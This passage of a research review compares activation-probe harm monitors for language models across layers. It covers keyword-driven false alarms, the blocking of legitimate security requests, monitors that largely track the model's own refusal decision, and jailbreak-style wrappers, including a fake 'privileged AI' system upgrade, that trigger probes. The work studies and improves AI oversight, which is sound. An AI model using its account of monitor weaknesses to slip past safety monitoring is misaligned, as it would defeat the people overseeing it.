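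Using a separate copy of a model only for monitoring saves the full 85% of compute, because the copy can stop at the chosen layer for every prompt. Running the first 15% of a 72B model takes roughly as much compute as running all of an 11B model. None of these studies tested which of the two would detect more. For truthfulness, at least, the evidence favours the smaller model, because the best layer was at 64% to 80% of depth in every size of Qwen2.5.

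## Does reading deeper stop a monitor from reacting to keywords?

"How to kill a Python process" is an ordinary programming question with an alarming word in it. A monitor that flags it has reacted to "kill" and missed what the whole phrase means. The case for fixing this by reading a deeper layer goes as follows:

1. Early layers mostly carry the words themselves.
2. Whether a request is harmful depends on how its words fit together.
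3. Deeper layers carry more information about how the words fit together.
4. A monitor on a deeper layer should therefore raise fewer false alarms on harmless uses of alarming words.

The first premise is only partly true, since context starts to enter in the first layer. The second is right about "kill", and experiments on negation and on relations between words support the third. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because deeper layers still carry the words. In most of the models that Li and Subramani tested, a linear probe could identify more than half of the dictionary words from the last layer. The argument also has to assume that a probe with access to both the words and the context will rely on the context. If every training example containing "kill" is harmful, though, the probe can learn to predict the label from the word alone.

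### False alarms at the last layer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. But on XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, including the Python question, they flagged 40% to 80% of the prompts as harmful. The paper doesn't break this figure down by layer, but its standard probe reads the last token at the last layer, where false alarms should be rare if the argument above is right.

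The table compares accuracy across layers, first on familiar data and then on AdvBench, a dataset the probes had not seen in training.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.2% / 24.0% | 99.7% / 38.4% | 99.6% / 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.9% / 23.3% | 99.6% / 31.7% | 99.5% / 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 97.1% / 32.5% | 99.9% / 46.0% | 99.6% / 43.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes fail in much the same way at every layer. Every AdvBench prompt is harmful, so the second figure in each cell is the share of harmful requests the probe caught. The experiment therefore measures misses rather than false alarms. In every model, the middle-layer probe caught 8 to 14 percentage points more than the first-layer probe, but even the best probe missed more than half of the harmful requests.

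The high first-layer scores on familiar data suggest that the training task was too easy. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases also scored 84% to 100% on it.

Wang and colleagues' probes had evidently learned the typical form of a harmful request as well as its keywords. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts, but classified 83% to 100% of them correctly after GPT-4o reworded them. A monitor that ignored vocabulary entirely could therefore still raise many false alarms.

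When asked directly, the models themselves correctly classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets as harmful or harmless. This suggests that the probes failed to use information the models had, although none of the datasets tested harmless requests with alarming wording.

### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

A security team analysing malware in an authorised investigation may ask questions that share much of their vocabulary with those of someone who wants to deploy it. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built 450 pairs of requests like these, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand.

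The main probe was the direction from the average of 100 harmless requests to the average of 100 harmful ones, all on a wide range of topics. Schwarz set the alarm threshold on a further 100 harmful requests:

τ = the 5th percentile of their scores, with an alarm if score > τ

By design, this catches about 95% of harmful requests. The table shows the results when Schwarz applied the same probes and thresholds to the 70 pairs of the main test.

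| Model | Layer read | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful caught | Legitimate blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 of 32 | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 98.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 19 of 40 | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 17 of 32 | 0.996 | 0.751 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 of 28 | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94.3% | 81.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 48 of 64 | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94.3% | 68.6% |

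All five probes read at least a third of the way through their models, yet they blocked most of the legitimate requests. The two that read deepest, more than 70% of the way through, blocked the fewest. Both are in Qwen models, so the difference could come from the model family rather than the depth.

In 83% to 93% of pairs, the harmful request scored higher than the legitimate one. A single threshold still fails because scores also depend on the topic, so a legitimate question about malware can score higher than a harmful request about something milder. Even with new thresholds chosen on matched pairs, the average error across the two classes was 23% to 33%.

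The same thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, far below the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues found. The two studies used different training data, token positions and thresholds, and any of these differences could explain the gap. A monitor can evidently do well on XSTest and still block nearly all legitimate work on a dangerous topic.

Changing the training labels helped much more. Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs from three of the models and tested them on pairs held out from training. AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995, and average error fell to between 4% and 11%. These probes read layer 13 in Llama and layer 15 in Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The original probes read later layers in Mistral and Qwen, so greater depth can't explain the improvement in those two models. The new probes also read only the last token of the request instead of combining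 all its tokens, which may have contributed.

With better training labels, the probes may still have learned only better keywords. When Schwarz trained a text classifier on the matched pairs using only counts of words and word pairs, it reached an AUROC of 0.955, so the two sides of a pair still differ in vocabulary. With the broad training data, the same classifier scored only 0.535 on the matched pairs, while the activation probes scored 0.701 to 0.860. The activations therefore carried information that generalised better than word counts.

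### Requiring evidence across a passage

A monitor can also combine tokens differently while reading the same layers. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies probes for conversations about biological and chemical weapons. Earlier probes gave most weight to the highest-scoring stretch of text, so a few technical terms could set off an alarm. One system still raised false alarms even though its training data included plenty of harmless text from the same field.

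The new probe gives each token a score z and averages it over a sliding window of 16 tokens. In training, it then averages the eight highest windows:

window score at t = mean of z over the 16 tokens ending at t

conversation score = mean of the 8 highest window scores

A second term in the training objective penalises uneven window scores in harmless conversations. The table compares the earlier sliding-window probe with the new one on biological conversations. "Ranking error" is 1 − AUROC. The "low-alarm score" is an AUROC restricted to false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, with those rates on a logarithmic scale.

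| Model | Ranking error, before | Ranking error, after | Low-alarm score, before | Low-alarm score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.60% | 1.79% | 65.4 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.98% | 2.28% | 60.9 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.33% | 1.61% | 70.5 | 84.6 |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, He and colleagues report that the new probe caught 35.55% more of the harmful conversations than the old one, apparently in percentage points. The gains were smaller for chemistry, where the low-alarm score in Llama rose from 78.9 to 81.7. Both probes read all the layers together, so none of this improvement came from reading deeper layers.

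A new window starts at every token, so neighboring windows overlap and the top eight are not independent pieces of evidence. A single token with an extreme score falls inside 16 windows and raises all of them equally, so it raises the average of the top eight as much as it raises the top one. Any protection against an isolated keyword therefore has to come from the token scores that the probe learns under this rule.

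He and colleagues tested whether probes react to keywords, using 448 harmless prompts that placed biological terms in settings such as crossword clues, code comments and translations. Every probe did worse on these prompts than on the main test, as did a language model they had fine-tuned as a classifier. The new probe's lead over the earlier one was larger on these prompts than on the main test, at 1.5 points of AUROC rather than 0.8 in Llama, and 2.7 rather than 0.7 in Qwen3. Most of the probes raised false alarms when players asked for advice about *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. Long technical conversations between experts also remained difficult.

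### Does a rising harm signal rule out keywords?

The best evidence for the original argument might seem to come from the way a harm signal grows across layers. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, learned a direction v(l) at every layer that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and measured how closely the prompt's last token pointed along it:

p(l) = cos(h(l), v(l))

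In Llama 3.1 8B, p(l) stayed near zero for about the first eight of 32 layers, then rose steadily for harmful prompts. For harmless prompts it stayed flat or fluctuated. Mohammad and Bayazıt interpret the rise as the model gradually inferring the intent of the request. They summarised each curve in seven numbers, such as its final height and the layer where it starts to rise, and trained a small classifier on them. The table gives average F1, which combines precision and recall, over eight benchmarks.

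| Layers and directions used | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early third | 80.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| Middle third | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Late third | 84.9 | 83.8 | 88.0 |
| All layers | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| All layers, random directions | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

The middle third of layers beats the early third by 3.8 to 4.8 points, depending on the model. But a pure keyword signal would also rise with depth at the last token, because attention has to carry information about the word "kill" to that position before a probe there can detect it. Jawahar and colleagues saw a similar rise at BERT's summary token.

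The study's controls leave this explanation open:

- Directions learned from different splits of the data had a cosine similarity above 0.97. A direction that tracked alarming vocabulary would be just as stable.
- Random directions scored 77 to 80, so the learned directions do add something. But a score that high from directions unrelated to harm suggests that much of the task depends on other things, such as prompt length or the mix of prompts in the benchmarks.
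- The final layer alone scored 84.7 in Llama, compared with 86.3 for the whole curve. The shape of the curve therefore helps, but keywords could affect the shape too.

XSTest comes closest to controlling for vocabulary. The classifier scored 90.8 to 95.8 on it across four models, but a classifier on the embedding layer of the same models scored 87.9 to 91.8, so most of the test seems solvable without much context. Schwarz's matched pairs would better test whether the curve rises in response to harmful intent or to a dangerous topic.

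### Monitors compared with the model's own refusals

A chat model's refusals also work as a harm detector and require nothing extra. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared 38 activation monitors on 15 models with the models' own refusals. They reworded existing requests so that harmful ones looked harmless or harmless ones looked harmful. The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, they set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused, then counted the harmful prompts each monitor caught.

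One of these monitors, Latent Guard, measures how much closer a vector lies to typical harmful prompts than to typical harmless ones, and averages the result over all layers. It caught 23% of harmful prompts, fewer than the model refused, when it read the last token of the user's request, and 44% when it read the last formatting token before the reply. The layers and the training prompts were the same in both cases.

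The higher figure comes mostly from reading the model's decision to refuse. Mishra and colleagues showed this with prompts that one model, A, refused and another, B, answered, or the reverse. On these prompts, π_AB is the chance that A's monitor scores a prompt A refused above one A answered, and π_BA is the same for B. They combined the two:

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

A score that depends only on the text gives 0, because whatever it gets right for one model, it gets wrong for the other. The median was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. The model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal gave 0.45.

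They also ran the monitor one layer at a time. Below 40% of depth, its readings at the token before the reply were as independent of the refusal decision as those at the end of the request. From 40–50% of depth upwards, the monitor tracked the decision increasingly closely, and it began to outperform the refusals at about the same depth. No layer at either token gave readings that were both independent of the decision and better than it. Reading deeper made this monitor more accurate, but largely by making it track the behaviour it was supposed to check.

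The monitor reading just before the reply also reproduced the model's mistakes. One harmless prompt asked for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Gemma 3 12B refused it, and this monitor flagged it. Llama 3 8B answered it, and only the monitor reading at the end of the request wrongly flagged it.

The researchers identified refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, which also inflated the measured advantage over refusals. Another model checked 135 replies that this method had counted as answers to harmful prompts and found that only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the rest were partial answers or refusals that used different wording.

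### What depth makes available and what training teaches

A simplified example separates the two influences. Suppose that at some layer, alarming vocabulary has strength a in a prompt's vector and harmful intent has strength c, along two unrelated directions. In the training data, the two always occur together. A probe with weights w_a and w_c can then reach a target score S for harmful prompts in many ways, as long as

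w_a·a + w_c·c = S

The usual penalty on large weights picks the smallest pair that works:

w_a = S·a / (a² + c²) and w_c = S·c / (a² + c²)

The Python question has the vocabulary without the intent, so its score is

w_a·a = S·a² / (a² + c²)

With the alarm threshold at S/2, the question sets off the alarm whenever a is greater than c. Reading a deeper layer helps only if intent is stronger relative to vocabulary there. Adding harmless prompts with alarming words to the training data pushes w_a towards zero at any layer where c is large enough to read. No amount of such data would help at the embedding layer, where c is close to zero.

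Depth should therefore matter most when the training data force a probe to use context, and the results of Balani and Panda (2026) fit this prediction. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, they trained probes at every layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B. The best layer was in the early to middle part of the network when the harmless prompts were easy to recognise, and substantially later when they were harder to tell from harmful ones. However, the probes read the last token of a prompt already formatted for a reply, and Mishra and colleagues found the refusal decision in deep layers, probably at the same token. The later peak could therefore reflect that decision as well as a better reading of the request.

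Mishra and colleagues tested the effect of training data by training probes on 2,000 examples of each class, including many harmless requests that sound harmful. They then set the threshold using only harmless prompts with alarming words. At the same false-alarm rate on those prompts, the probes caught 47 to 57 percentage points more harmful prompts than the refusals did. A classifier trained on the same examples, but using sentence embeddings from a separate model, gained only 3 points. The probes evidently learned to use a distinction that was available in the activations but not in the sentence embeddings, once the training examples required it.

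But the same thresholds produced false alarms elsewhere. When applied at the end of the request, the linear probe flagged 59% of harmless questions written in the style of a jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules. The models refused about 4% of these. One of the questions was about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science, placed inside a fictitious system upgrade addressed to a "privileged AI". The extra training had made the probe less sensitive to alarming words, but the jailbreak wrapper still triggered it.
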